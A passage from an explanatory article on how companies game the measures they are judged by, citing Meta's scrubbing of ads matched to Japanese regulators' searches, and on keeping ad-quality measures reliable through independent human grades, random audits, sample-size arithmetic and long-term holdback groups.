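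A company can also adapt to the way it is measured. Meta learned that Japanese regulators judged its progress by searching its public Ad Library, a database of the ads it runs. Staff identified the search terms that people in Japan used most to find scams, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Within a few months, they were finding none for days at a time. Stone said this wasn't misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Removing them helped users, but ads that didn't match those searches could stay up, so the regulators' searches no longer showed how common scams were.

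### Keeping the measures reliable

One remedy is to use some measures that don't depend on the system being judged. Bottou and colleagues tuned squashing with the clicks of real users, rather than taking the common approach of replaying the auctions with clicks predicted by Bing's click model. Squashing is meant to compensate for errors in the click model, so using that model to choose the exponent would be unwise. Pinterest similarly uses human grades to judge changes to its relevance model.

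If the grades used in ranking rise by 5 per cent after a launch, but human grades that the system has never seen rise by only 1 per cent, most of the improvement probably isn't real. The human grades stay useful as a check only as long as the team doesn't use them to choose between dozens of versions, because it would then also favour versions that the human grades overrate by mistake.

Fresh audits can find problems that a fixed definition excludes. In 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff concluded that only 23 per cent of them broke the company's rules. A measure based on those rules would have missed the rest, which the staff said violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Horwitz ran an audit for Reuters by placing ads that offered a return of 10 per cent a week. The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000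 people before he ended the test. Small audits like these can show that a system fails, but they can't establish how often it does.

To estimate how often people see deceptive ads, auditors need a random sample of the ads shown, and the people running the system shouldn't know in advance which ads or searches it will cover. If 2 per cent of ads are deceptive, a sample of 1,000 gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1.1 to 2.9 per cent. Reliably detecting a fall from 2 to 1 per cent takes about 2,300 ads before the change and the same number after.

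A company can also test its decision rule on long experiments it has already run. It applies the rule to the proxies measured after two weeks and checks whether the decision matches the result months later. Google's long studies suggest, for example, that a rule based on ad relevance and landing-page quality needs a longer test when the page design changes.

Suppose a company has 50 such experiments, and 10 of the changes tested turned out to be bad. A strict veto would have caught 9 of the bad changes but also blocked 20 of the 40 good ones. A looser veto would have caught 8 bad changes and blocked 6 good ones. If launching a bad change does four times as much harm as blocking a good one, the looser veto is better, with a total harm of 14 units against 24. But ten bad changes is a small sample, and catching 8 of them is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent.

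Old experiments also become less relevant as advertisers, users and the system change, so it helps to keep a small random group of users on last year's version. Comparing this group with other users shows the combined effect of everything launched since then, including the many losses that were each too small to trigger a veto. Keeping the old version working takes a lot of engineering time, and the comparison measures little of the effect on advertisers, because their bids apply to both versions.
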